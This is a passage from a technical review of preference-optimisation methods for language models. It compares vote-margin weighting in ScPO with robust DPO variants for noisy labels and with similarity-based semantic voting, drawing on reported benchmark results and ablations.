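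Zhang and colleagues prove that soft labels equal to the true preference probabilities give a less variable loss than hard labels, but the benefit shrinks as the probabilities become less accurate. They also used DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on completely random labels, and it memorised nearly all of them within three passes. A finite target should help most when a model memorises labels like this, while a weight should help least.

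None of these experiments used votes among sampled answers. They suggest that soft labels are most useful when plain DPO overfits or when many labels are wrong, provided that the probabilities are reasonably accurate. The effect of soft labels on mathematics remains uncertain. Training Llama-3-8B on general preference data with DPO lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 46.3% to 38.7%, while DP3O, which uses soft labels, lowered it to 43.3%.

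### ScPO against other training methods

Prasad and colleagues tested ScPO on reasoning tasks with Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024. Its scores are far below those of current models, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the scores themselves. The table gives accuracy after two rounds, except for the reward-model run on ZebraLogic, which had only one. The model answered each problem once, always choosing its most probable next token.

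| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.17% | 14.46% | 11.6% |
| Imitating majority answers | 56.71% | 16.96% | 16.8% |
| Pairs labelled by a reward model | 50.11% | 18.08% | 11.3% |
| ScPO | 63.91% | 19.72% | 18.1% |
| Pairs labelled with correct answers | 64.29% | 20.32% | Not tested |

On both mathematics benchmarks, ScPO came within a percentage point of the accuracy reached by training with correct answers. Results were similar in a repeat with Llama-3.1 8B, where ScPO raised accuracy from 43.14% to 64.22% on GSM8K and from 15.70% to 23.20% on MATH, while training with correct answers reached 65.50% and 22.86%.

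This does not show that votes are as accurate as an answer key, because ScPO also trained on problems the model had written, which had no key and made up most of its data in the second round. When Prasad and colleagues combined known answers with votes, they gave pairs with known answers a weight of 1 and weighted the rest by vote margin. Llama-3 8B then reached 66.64% on GSM8K and 20.48% on MATH, so known answers still helped.

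The ZebraLogic result needs more caution because only the test puzzles were public, and Prasad and colleagues trained on them, without their solutions, and on reworded versions. The score therefore does not measure performance on unfamiliar puzzles. ScPO's 18.1% is slightly above the 17.2% of the much larger Llama-3 70B, but the difference is within the margin of error for 1,000 puzzles. Training helped mostly on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%, still below the larger model's 3.6%.

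Comparing ScPO with imitation shows how much the rejected responses contribute. ScPO scored 7.2 points higher on GSM8K and 2.8 points higher on MATH. Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence for a weighted preference loss, but their unweighted version had most of the same advantage, beating imitation by 5.9 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH.

### The weight on its own

To isolate the effect of the weight, Prasad and colleagues trained on the same preference pairs with w set to 1, keeping the likelihood term in the loss and the vote threshold. The table shows accuracy for single answers and for a vote among eight samples. The standard errors are approximate and treat the two test results as independent. Since both models answered the same problems, the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller.

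| Test and round | Unweighted | Weighted | Difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, single answer, round 1 | 58.53% | 61.03% | +2.50 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K, single answer, round 2 | 62.62% | 63.91% | +1.29 | 1.9 |
| MATH, single answer, round 1 | 15.92% | 17.36% | +1.44 | 0.7 |
| MATH, single answer, round 2 | 18.74% | 19.72% | +0.98 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K, eight-way vote, round 1 | 69.07% | 71.49% | +2.42 | 1.8 |
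| GSM8K, eight-way vote, round 2 | 69.90% | 71.11% | +1.21 | 1.8 |
| MATH, eight-way vote, round 1 | 25.34% | 25.70% | +0.36 | 0.9 |
| MATH, eight-way vote, round 2 | 25.58% | 24.58% | −1.00 | 0.9 |

Prasad and colleagues say that the weighted loss did better in all cases, but in the second round it scored a point lower on MATH when each model's answer was chosen by a vote among its samples. That difference is about as large as its standard error, so it may be due to chance. Or weighting may have made the model's samples more alike, leaving fewer errors for a vote to correct.

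The weight improved single answers in all four comparisons, but the results are not independent, because each second-round model builds on a first round. The first-round gains on GSM8K and MATH, taken together, are unlikely to be due only to which problems were in the tests. However, a training run's score can also depend on its random seed, which sets such things as the order of the pairs. Each version was trained only once, so this variation was not measured.

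The benefit of weighting also depends on the task. In the first round on MATH, unweighted training gained 1.5 points over the original model and weighting added another 1.4, about half of the total gain. On GSM8K, weighting accounted for an eighth of the gain. This fits the idea that weighting is more useful when more of the labels are wrong.

In the second round on GSM8K, Prasad and colleagues required at least six votes out of eight, which removed the pairs with the weakest votes. Apart from pairs that used the extra samples, the only possible weights were 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. Because the weights varied so little, weighting can be expected to produce a smaller gain than in the first round.

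A looser threshold would let the weight vary more across pairs, but the weight does not seem able to replace the threshold. On MATH, the weighted loss with the loosest threshold reached 15.44%, while the unweighted loss with a threshold of half the votes reached 15.92%. The threshold alone thus did at least as well as the weight with little thresholding, and the two together did best, at 17.36%.

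Other work that weights preference pairs does not establish whether the weight itself helps. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustFlow*, reused the ScPO loss to train models that plan how several AI agents should divide up a task. On a set of programming problems, adding this training stage made the plans much more consistent when the instructions were reworded, but the share of problems solved fell from 83.9% to 81.9%. They did not test the stage without the weight. The method from Abas and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy from 58.7% with plain DPO to 62.8%, but it also added a reward for well-structured reasoning, so the weight may have contributed only part of the gain.

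### A fair test of the weight

Setting w to 1 removes the link between a pair's votes and its influence, but it also raises the average weight from roughly a half to 1. This makes the gradients larger, which can act like a higher learning rate. Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, largely cancels a constant change in scale, but the change may still affect other parts of training, such as limits on the size of each update. A fair comparison therefore has to keep the average weight the same.

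Even when the average weights are equal, uneven weights could have an effect of their own. A useful control is to shuffle the real vote-margin weights among the pairs. The set of weights stays the same, but a pair from a 7-to-1 vote may get the weight of a pair from a 4-to-1 vote. If the shuffled weights work as well as the real ones, agreement is not the cause of the gain.

| Version | Weight or label for each pair | What the comparison with vote-margin weights tests |
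|---|---|---|
| Vote-margin weights | w from the votes | – |
| Constant weight | Average of w for every pair | Whether weighting helps beyond changing the step size |
| Shuffled weights | The same values of w in random order | Whether the link with agreement matters |
| Soft label | p from the votes, scaled to the same average first step | Whether a finite target works better |

All four versions should use the same pairs and the same total amount of training, but the learning rate and β should be tuned separately for each, because tuning could easily change the result. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, the loss that scales the margin worked best at β = 0.3 and plain DPO worked best at 0.1, so using one value for both would have favoured one of them.

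Each version also needs to be trained with several seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, about eight runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.4 points, the size of the first-round gain on MATH. Detecting a gain of one point would take about 16 runs per version. Some of these runs should start from freshly sampled responses, because the pairs also depend on random sampling.

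The test should cover at least two thresholds, including a loose one under which the votes vary widely. It should also evaluate every checkpoint, because a weight that helps after one pass may make no difference after ten. A few hundred pairs with known answers would show how the gain arises. If weighting works as intended, βg should rise more slowly than with shuffled weights on reversed pairs from close votes, and at least as fast, probably faster, on reversed pairs from clear votes.

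## Other ways to discount unreliable pairs

Researchers designed most other corrections for human preference data, where each pair usually has a single label and no votes. They estimate how unreliable a label is from an assumed error rate for the whole dataset, the model's own margins, or a second model. Researchers usually test these methods by flipping a known share of labels at random. Majority-vote errors follow the model's misconceptions, so good results in such tests carry over only partly to majority-vote labels.

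### One flip rate for the whole dataset

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same chance ε of pointing the wrong way. Write z for βg and ℓ(z) for the DPO loss −log σ(z), so that ℓ(−z) is the loss for the same pair with its label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, mixes the two:

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z)

This is the soft-label loss with p = 1 − ε for every pair. Robust DPO (rDPO), the corrected loss from Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales:

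((1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)) / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction makes the loss unbiased, so over many randomly flipped pairs, rDPO has the same average loss as DPO on clean labels. Let z be the margin in the true order. With probability 1 − ε, the label is correct and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε, the label is flipped and the loss is the same expression with z and −z exchanged. In the average, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel and ℓ(z) has the coefficient ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

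Plain DPO gives each pair a pull of 1 − σ(z). cDPO reduces this by ε, while rDPO increases it by ε/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the effect when the model must give every pair the same margin and the assumed flip rate is correct.

| Flip rate | Best βg with DPO | Best βg with cDPO | Pull of rDPO at βg = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
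| 40% | 0.41 | 0.08 | 2.50 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5.00 |

In this setting cDPO counts the noise twice. With 30% of the labels flipped, plain DPO already learns a preference probability of 0.70, and smoothing these labels lowers it to 0.58. Smoothing is more useful when the model can memorise individual pairs, because it gives each pair a finite target.

Experiments with random flips are consistent with the table. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for two passes over 19,852 general comparisons and gave both corrections the true flip rate. The figures are win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, judged by a reward model and averaged over three seeds.

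| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, found the same order with Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogue. At flip rates from 20% to 40%, rDPO won more comparisons with plain DPO than it lost, while cDPO lost more than it won.

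rDPO becomes unstable as ε nears one half. At 45%, its loss is 5.5 times the ordinary loss minus 4.5 times the reversed one, so the useful signal is a small difference between two large terms. An overestimate of ε is also dangerous. If fewer labels are flipped than the formula assumes, the loss has no lower bound, and training can reduce it forever by widening the margins. The same happens whenever the model can fit a pair separately, as it often can with self-generated pairs.

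Another option needs no estimate of ε. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the DPO loss with one for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K, such as the sigmoid loss σ(−z). If labels are flipped with probability ε, the average loss is (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK. This is the original loss rescaled and shifted, so the same model minimises it as long as ε is below one half.

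Nishimori and colleagues also prove that separate flip rates for the two labels reduce to a single rate in preference data. Swapping the order of two responses swaps the label, so ordering them at random averages the two rates. If 80% of pairs favour the response listed first and their labels never flip, while half the labels on the other 20% flip, the overall rate is 10%.

This result applies to errors that depend on the label, not on the content of the prompt. Errors in voted labels cluster on particular prompts, so they don't meet this condition and no single ε describes them.

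### The model's current margin

A pair that contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs is more likely to have a wrong label. Plain DPO gives such a pair the largest gradient weight, and several corrections reduce that weight. They all depend on the labels being right often enough for the model's margins to be informative.

Distributionally robust DPO (Dr.DPO), introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replaces the average loss over N pairs with

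−T log( (1/N) Σ exp(−ℓ(zᵢ)/T) )

The temperature T is separate from the sampling temperature. Each pair's usual DPO gradient is multiplied by an extra weight proportional to σ(zᵢ)^(1/T), so pairs whose labels already match the model's preferences count for more. When T is very large, the method reduces to plain DPO.

In the earlier example, with correct pairs at βg = 2 and reversed pairs at −2, plain DPO stops improving if 12% of the pairs are reversed. With T = 2 the break-even point rises to 27%, because each reversed pair has only 2.7 times the weight of a correct one in the gradient. With T = 1 all pairs have equal weight, so the correct ones outweigh the reversed ones as long as they are the majority. At T = 1 Dr.DPO has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss, because its objective is the logarithm of the average σ(z).

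Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, go further and remove pairs. Their method alternates between training and filtering, and each filtering step drops a set share of pairs with the highest losses. During training, it replaces the usual pull q = 1 − σ(z) with

4a/(1 + a)² × q(1 + a(1 − q))

where a is at least 1. For a = 4, this is 0.96 at βg = 0, peaks at 1 when q is 0.625, and falls back towards 0.64 as the model contradicts the label more strongly. The suppression is therefore partial, and the filter has to do the rest. A further step samples new responses for the discarded prompts.

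Liang and colleagues assume that labels are flipped at random and argue that the plain DPO loss is a poor way to filter out the flipped pairs. If 30% of labels are flipped and people prefer the better response only 60% of the time, a correct pair is sure to have a lower loss than a flipped one only when the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. When one answer is certainly right, the same formula widens this margin to 20 points. Filtering by loss should therefore be easier in mathematics than in general conversation, provided the wrong labels are random.

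Neither method can use a reversed label as evidence for the opposite order. Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), from Luo and colleagues, can. It models the probability of the observed label as

wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z)

Here w, unlike the pair weight in ScPO, is the probability that the label matches the true preference. At w = 1 the loss is plain DPO, at w = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 the label is reversed. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's predicted preference clearly contradicts the label.

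After a first DPO run, the method divides each pair's margin by a robust estimate of the spread of all margins. If the model contradicts the label by s of these units and s exceeds a cut-off c, the first update simplifies to

w = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−s))

With the cut-off of 0.85 that Luo and colleagues used for language models, a contradiction of 2 units gives w = 0.66 and one of 4 units gives 0.58. Later updates lower w further, but with these settings it stays above one half, so the method discounts suspect labels without reversing them. The pull falls proportionally more than w does. At βg = −2, a w of 0.6 cuts the pull from 0.88 to 0.05.

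Posterior label correction DPO (PLC-DPO), from Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, assigns every pair partly to each of three states: clean, flipped and tied. It subtracts the running average from the pair's margin and divides by the running standard deviation. With s for the result, the weights of the states are proportional to

- π_clean × exp(s/a) for clean,
- π_flip × exp(−s/a) for flipped,
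- π_tie × exp(−|s|/b) for tied,

where the π values are starting preferences and a and b control how sharply the weights respond. The loss combines ℓ(z), ℓ(−z) and a tie term log(1 + exp(|z|)), which is lowest when the margin is zero. The method starts with plain DPO and then mixes in this corrected loss, most strongly for pairs that clearly belong to one state.

Subtracting the average can move a pair towards the flipped state even when the model's margin supports its label. For example, if most margins are near 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair at 0.5 has s = −1.5. RW-DPO avoids this by not shifting the zero point.

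In the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, both methods beat clean-label DPO even when some of their training labels were flipped. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rates against clean-label DPO were 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1%, and PLC-DPO's were 53.7%, 54.2% and 54.0%. Better detection of flipped labels cannot fully explain these results. Luo and colleagues found that the share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs was no larger than the flip rate, as expected from random targeting. RW-DPO put 26% to 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, yet did no better overall. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of the benefit may come from restraining pairs with low margins, whatever their labels.

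Cho and colleagues report more targeted corrections. With 20% of the labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO averaged a 60.5% win rate against plain DPO. ROPO came close to PLC-DPO on clean data from one dataset (59.6% against 60.7%), but it averaged 46.7% over all 57 combinations and fell to 12.7% in the worst case. A method that discards pairs can evidently do badly when its settings do not suit the data.

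### When the margin confirms the mistake

Every margin is zero at the start of DPO, so these methods must first train on the labels they are meant to check. Cho and colleagues delay the correction in PLC-DPO for this reason. When they removed the delay and the confidence test, its average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly below plain DPO's.

After that first stage, the model's margin on a pair mostly reflects what it learned from similar pairs. Suppose the vote on the pens problem gives the wrong answer, $36, but the labels on most other unit-price problems are right. The model learns the general method, its margin on the bad pair turns negative, and a margin-based correction discounts the label. Vote-margin weighting could not do this, because it would give a high weight to a wrong answer that most samples agreed on.

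When a misconception is common, the correction strengthens it. Suppose that 70% of the labels on unit-price problems favour the same mistake and the model must treat all these problems alike. Plain DPO gives the wrong order a probability of 70%. An rDPO loss set for a flip rate of 20% raises this to 83%. Dr.DPO with T = 1 keeps pushing it towards 100%, because it discounts the labels that disagree with the model, and these are now the correct ones. RW-DPO or PLC-DPO could even reverse the correct labels.

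The data alone cannot show which side is wrong. Luo and colleagues note that their model of the labels fits equally well if we negate every label and replace every w with 1 − w. The initial DPO run determines which of these two readings the method adopts, so its preferences must be roughly correct. In the theory for RW-DPO, this condition holds when flips are random and the data are balanced, but it can fail when flips depend on a feature of the pair, even if only a minority of labels are flipped.

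Simulations show that patterned errors are harder to handle. Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the true preference direction and the learned one in a linear model.

| Wrong labels | DPO | RW-DPO | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on clear-cut pairs | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.078 |
| Random | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| Tied to an irrelevant feature | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |

RW-DPO removed most of the avoidable error only when the flips fell on clear-cut pairs. With patterned flips, it removed about 6% of it. (The flip rates differ, at 5% to 10% for clear-cut pairs and 10% to 40% for the others, so the first row is also an easier problem.)

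Even a perfect model of preferences could not identify every flipped label. If the true margin is βg = 2 and flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, the best possible guess about whether a single label was flipped is wrong 12% of the time. In the language-model runs, RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so at least half of the pairs it flagged were correct.

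Self-generated labels make the circularity worse, because the same model produces the responses, the votes and the margins. Cho and colleagues list errors shared by the trained model and its reference model as a limitation of PLC-DPO. With self-generated pairs, the labels can share those errors too.

### A learned weight or a second model

A method can learn how to turn the margin into a weight instead of using a fixed formula. PACMR-DPO, from Qu and colleagues, trains a small network alongside the language model. The network takes the difference and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for the pair's DPO loss. A response's implicit reward is β times the change in its log-probability since the start of training.

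The network needs some measure of whether its weights are good. Earlier methods used a small set of pairs with trusted labels. Qu and colleagues use consistency under rewording:

1. Take a trial training step with the current weights.
2. Translate some prompts from English into Chinese and back, leaving the responses unchanged.
3. Keep the pairs for which the updated model prefers one response with a probability of at least 60%.
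4. Adjust the weighting network so that a training step makes the model more likely to express the same preference for the reworded prompt.
5. Recompute the weights and take the real training step.

When 20% of the labels in a summarisation dataset were flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On dialogue, also with 40% flipped, they were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

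The next table gives the win rate minus the loss rate against plain DPO on 800 prompts, as judged by GPT-5.1. The fixed weight is σ(βg), which is not learned.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Dr.DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 | +40 | +44 | +24 |
| Fixed weight | +44 | +53 | +37 | +45 | +49 | +20 |
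| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

The learned weight clearly helped in two of the six settings, summaries at 40% and dialogue at 30%. In the other four, it led the fixed weight by at most 4 points, which could be due to chance because the standard error of a difference between two methods is about 3.5 points. The fixed weight and Dr.DPO had similar scores, as expected if Dr.DPO ran at T = 1, where the two produce gradients in the same direction.

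PACMR-DPO also did about as well as a version trained with trusted labels, which makes it attractive when no answer key exists. But a weighting network that rewards stable preferences has no basis for discounting mistakes that a model makes consistently, and most of the errors that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made on financial questions persisted after rewording.

A second model can supply evidence that the first one lacks. In confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO), Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model on human labels for 30% of a dataset. The small model then scores the responses in the remaining pairs, labels each pair by the higher score, and sets its weight to

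2σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − 1

where r⁺ and r⁻ are its scores for the chosen and rejected responses. If p is the small model's probability that its label is right, this is 2p − 1, the weight that matches a soft label at the first training step.

The small models had 125 million and 500 million parameters and agreed with human labels only 63% to 69% of the time. Afzali and colleagues measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above the model's response before preference training. CW-PO with DPO averaged 60.3% across three datasets on a 13-billion-parameter OPT model and 75.6% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. An earlier method that used unweighted labels from a small model averaged 57.9% and 74.8%.

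Those gains do not show the effect of the weight alone, because the earlier method also trained its labelling model differently and got less accurate labels. A better test used the same labels and changed only the weight. Training with the weight 2p − 1 scored an average of 72.7% over three versions of a dialogue dataset, compared with 69.4% for p itself, which never falls below one half. Weighting also beat keeping only the 30% most confident pairs in all six comparisons. Each figure comes from a single run.

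CW-PO also scored higher than training on human labels in most settings, but that comparison is less reliable because the runs with human labels started from different supervised models, and the score measures improvement over the starting model.

For self-generated labels, a second model is useful mainly because its errors are partly independent of the first model's. If a vote strongly favours $36 and a separately trained judge prefers the response that reached $12, the disagreement is a sign that the pair may be unreliable, which further votes could not provide. However, training the judge requires a labelled dataset, and both models will still make some of the same errors.

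### Combining votes with a robust loss

None of the methods so far uses votes. Prompt-conditional Dr.DPO (PC-Dr.DPO), from Wang, Wang and colleagues, does. It aims only at errors from sampling variation, since votes cannot reveal a wrong population majority. The method applies the Dr.DPO loss separately to the pairs from each prompt, and sets that prompt's temperature from the vote:

T = T₀ × (vote share of the leading answer)

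with T₀ = 2 in the experiments. A nearly unanimous vote gives a temperature near 2 and fairly even weights among the prompt's pairs. A fragmented vote gives a lower temperature, which shifts weight towards the pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. Those pairs have the smallest pull, so the shift makes the prompt's update more cautious.

Wang, Wang and colleagues prove a version of this. If every pair's ∇g has norm at most G, the norm of the prompt's gradient is at most βG times the weighted average pull, and that average never rises as the temperature falls. The actual update could still grow while this bound shrinks, because gradients from different pairs partly cancel when the weights are even, and concentrating the weight on a few pairs can reduce that cancellation.

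ScPO instead shrinks a prompt's whole contribution when the vote is weak. To compare the two approaches, suppose a prompt has three pairs, with βg at 1, 0 and −1.

| | Vote of 7 to 1 | Vote of 5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in PC-Dr.DPO | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Weight of the pair at βg = 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Weight of the pair at βg = 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Weight of the pair at βg = −1 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
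| Average pull with PC-Dr.DPO | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Average pull with equal weights times the vote margin | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Vote-margin weighting gives the close vote a third of the influence of the clear one, while PC-Dr.DPO gives the two nearly equal influence. PC-Dr.DPO's weights always sum to 1 within a prompt, so a weak vote can redistribute weight among that prompt's pairs but not reduce the total.

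Redistribution also cannot separate right labels from wrong ones on the same prompt. All of a prompt's pairs prefer the same answer, so they are all in the correct order if that answer is right, and each is either reversed or has two wrong answers if it is wrong. Dr.DPO can discount a bad prompt in favour of good ones because it compares pairs across the whole dataset, but PC-Dr.DPO does not make that comparison.

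The temperature may also have little effect in practice. Wang, Wang and colleagues sample new responses at each training step and reset the reference model to the current one. Every margin is then zero at the step's first update, so the weights are equal at any temperature. Later updates in the step start from small margins. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, a pair with g = 2 gets only 17% more weight than one with g = −2 after a 5-to-3 vote, and 12% more after a 7-to-1 vote.

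### Thirty settings and one ablation

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested PC-Dr.DPO on four Qwen models and one Llama model, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The six benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500, GPQA Diamond and the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Each model trained on a benchmark's questions without their answers, with 32 samples and eight pairs per prompt, and was then tested on the same questions. The scores are averages over 32 samples per question, measured at the end of training to avoid picking the checkpoint with the best score.

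The three baselines also learn without being given answers, through reinforcement learning. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) rewards responses that match the majority answer, Co-Reward rewards agreement across different versions of a question, and RENT rewards certainty. PC-Dr.DPO beat the best of them in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in six, but in two of those ties every method's training had collapsed.

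| Model | AMC: before | AMC: TTRL | AMC: PC-Dr.DPO | MATH500: before | MATH500: TTRL | MATH500: PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.0% | 33.6% | 32.3% | 50.7% | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 34.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.1% | 52.7% | 53.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 46.8% | 53.7% | 55.9% | 73.2% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.5% | 29.9% | 34.6% | 40.3% | 57.4% | 58.4% |

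TTRL also achieves most of the improvement over the original models, so that improvement comes from training on majority answers in general. PC-Dr.DPO's average lead over TTRL is 1.4 points on AMC and 1.0 on MATH500. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

The larger leads are on the MMLU-Pro questions, mostly because some baselines scored below the untrained model. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 39.5% before training, 10.9% after TTRL and 45.3% after PC-Dr.DPO. This is a practical advantage, but many parts of the method could explain it. PC-Dr.DPO trains on pairs instead of rewards, picks the majority answer by a score instead of a plain count, and keeps a cache of earlier answers. The comparison did not include plain DPO or ordinary Dr.DPO on the same samples.

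Wang, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the temperature more closely in an ablation on Qwen2.5 3B, where they fixed T at 2 for every prompt and left the rest of the method unchanged.

| Temperature | AMC | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 42.0% | 72.3% |
| Proportional to vote share | 45.8% | 73.3% |

AMC has 83 problems, so the difference of 3.8 points is about three problems. On MATH500, the difference is five problems out of 500. Each version has only one score, with no measure of variation between runs. The constant version also had a higher average temperature, since a vote share is at most 1. Testing a constant temperature equal to the average of the varying ones, or the same temperatures shuffled among the prompts, would show whether the link to the votes matters. Given how little the weights can vary when margins are small, the AMC gain could well be due to chance.

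The last table compares how ScPO and each of the other methods would treat a pair whose chosen answer has most of the votes but is wrong.

| Method | Signal of doubt | Assumption about the noise | Effect on a confidently wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | One flip rate | Random flips at a known rate | Limits the margin, as for every pair |
| rDPO | One flip rate | Random flips at a known rate below one half | Strengthens the wrong label's pull, as for every pair |
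| Dr.DPO | Model's margin | Labels that the model contradicts are less reliable | Discounts it if other pairs have taught the model otherwise |
| ROPO | Model's margin and loss | Random flips | Discounts or drops it if its loss is high |
| RW-DPO | Model's margin | Most labels are right and the first DPO run points the right way | Discounts or reverses it if the model clearly disagrees |
| PLC-DPO | Margin relative to the average | Low margins indicate flips or ties | May reverse it, but may also reverse correct labels |
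| PACMR-DPO | Learned from margins and rewording | Good weights make preferences stable under rewording | Keeps it if the mistake is stable |
| CW-PO | Second model's confidence | The second model's confidence tracks accuracy | Can correct it if the second model does not share the mistake |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Vote share and margins within the prompt | Weak votes are sensitive to resampling | Treats it as reliable and weights its pairs almost evenly |
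| ScPO | Vote margin | Clear votes are more often right | Gives it a high weight |

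## Measuring agreement when answers cannot be matched exactly

Voting requires final answers that a program can match, and summaries, explanations and advice have no such answers. Two good summaries of an article may not share a sentence, so exact-answer voting would give each response one vote and every pair a vote margin of zero. Several methods therefore replace the vote count with a score for how much a response has in common with the other samples for the same prompt. Most use this score only to choose the two responses in a pair, then train with ordinary DPO.

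### A vote margin from a similarity matrix

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a model answers the question "Why is it warmer in summer?" four times, with these similarities:

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
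|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.750 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.700 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.725 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.475 |

Each average includes the response's similarity to itself, just as a response counts towards its own vote. If similarity were 1 for matching answers and 0 for all others, the average would equal the vote share, so the difference between two averages can replace the vote margin. Pairing the most typical response, A, with the least typical, D, gives w = 0.750 − 0.475 = 0.275.

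A cut-off gives a different weight. If a similarity of 0.6 or more counts as a match, A, B and C form a group of three and D stands alone, so the vote margin is 0.5. The weight also depends on the embedding model. A model that placed every similarity halfway between its present value and 1 would keep the responses in the same order but halve w to 0.14, so a raw difference in similarity has no fixed meaning as a probability.

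Typical responses can also be wrong. If A, B and C all say that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, and D correctly explains the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis, a pair with A as the preferred response and D as the rejected one has its labels reversed.

### Semantic voting

Semantic voting, from Jiang and colleagues, adds a filter before it compares responses.

1. Draw 64 responses to a prompt and embed each one.
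2. Cluster the embeddings and keep only the largest cluster.
3. Score each response in that cluster by its average similarity to the others.
4. Take the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.
5. Train with unweighted DPO.

On the summer question, the filter would probably remove D. The method would then prefer A to C by only 0.07, although both responses are wrong. This pair is less harmful than the reversed pair it replaces, but D's correct explanation would not be used in training.

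ScPO does the opposite and takes its rejected response from the smallest group. When Jiang and colleagues took theirs from the smallest cluster, the trained models were consistently and significantly worse. A rare final answer in mathematics is usually wrong, but a summary in a small cluster may only differ in emphasis.

The main experiments covered translation into English and summarisation, with six Qwen and Llama models. The most similar baselines also used DPO, but chose pairs by the model's own grades or by its confidence in each response. Semantic voting beat self-grading in 31 of 33 combinations of model and task, and confidence-based selection in 26, according to learned metrics that compare meaning. The table gives the scores for translation from German; higher is better.

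| Model | Before training | Self-grading | Confidence | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.1 | 9.2 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4 | 18.5 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.9 | 9.9 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.1 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 20.9 |

Semantic voting's advantage is mostly reliability. Confidence sometimes produced a larger gain but ruined some models, while semantic voting never did serious damage. Building pairs with semantic voting also took at most a few per cent of the time the baselines needed. The models trained on the test's source texts, without the reference translations, but their average score on other translation tests still rose, from 17.9 to 20.2 for the smallest Qwen model and from 9.1 to 9.7 for the smallest Llama.

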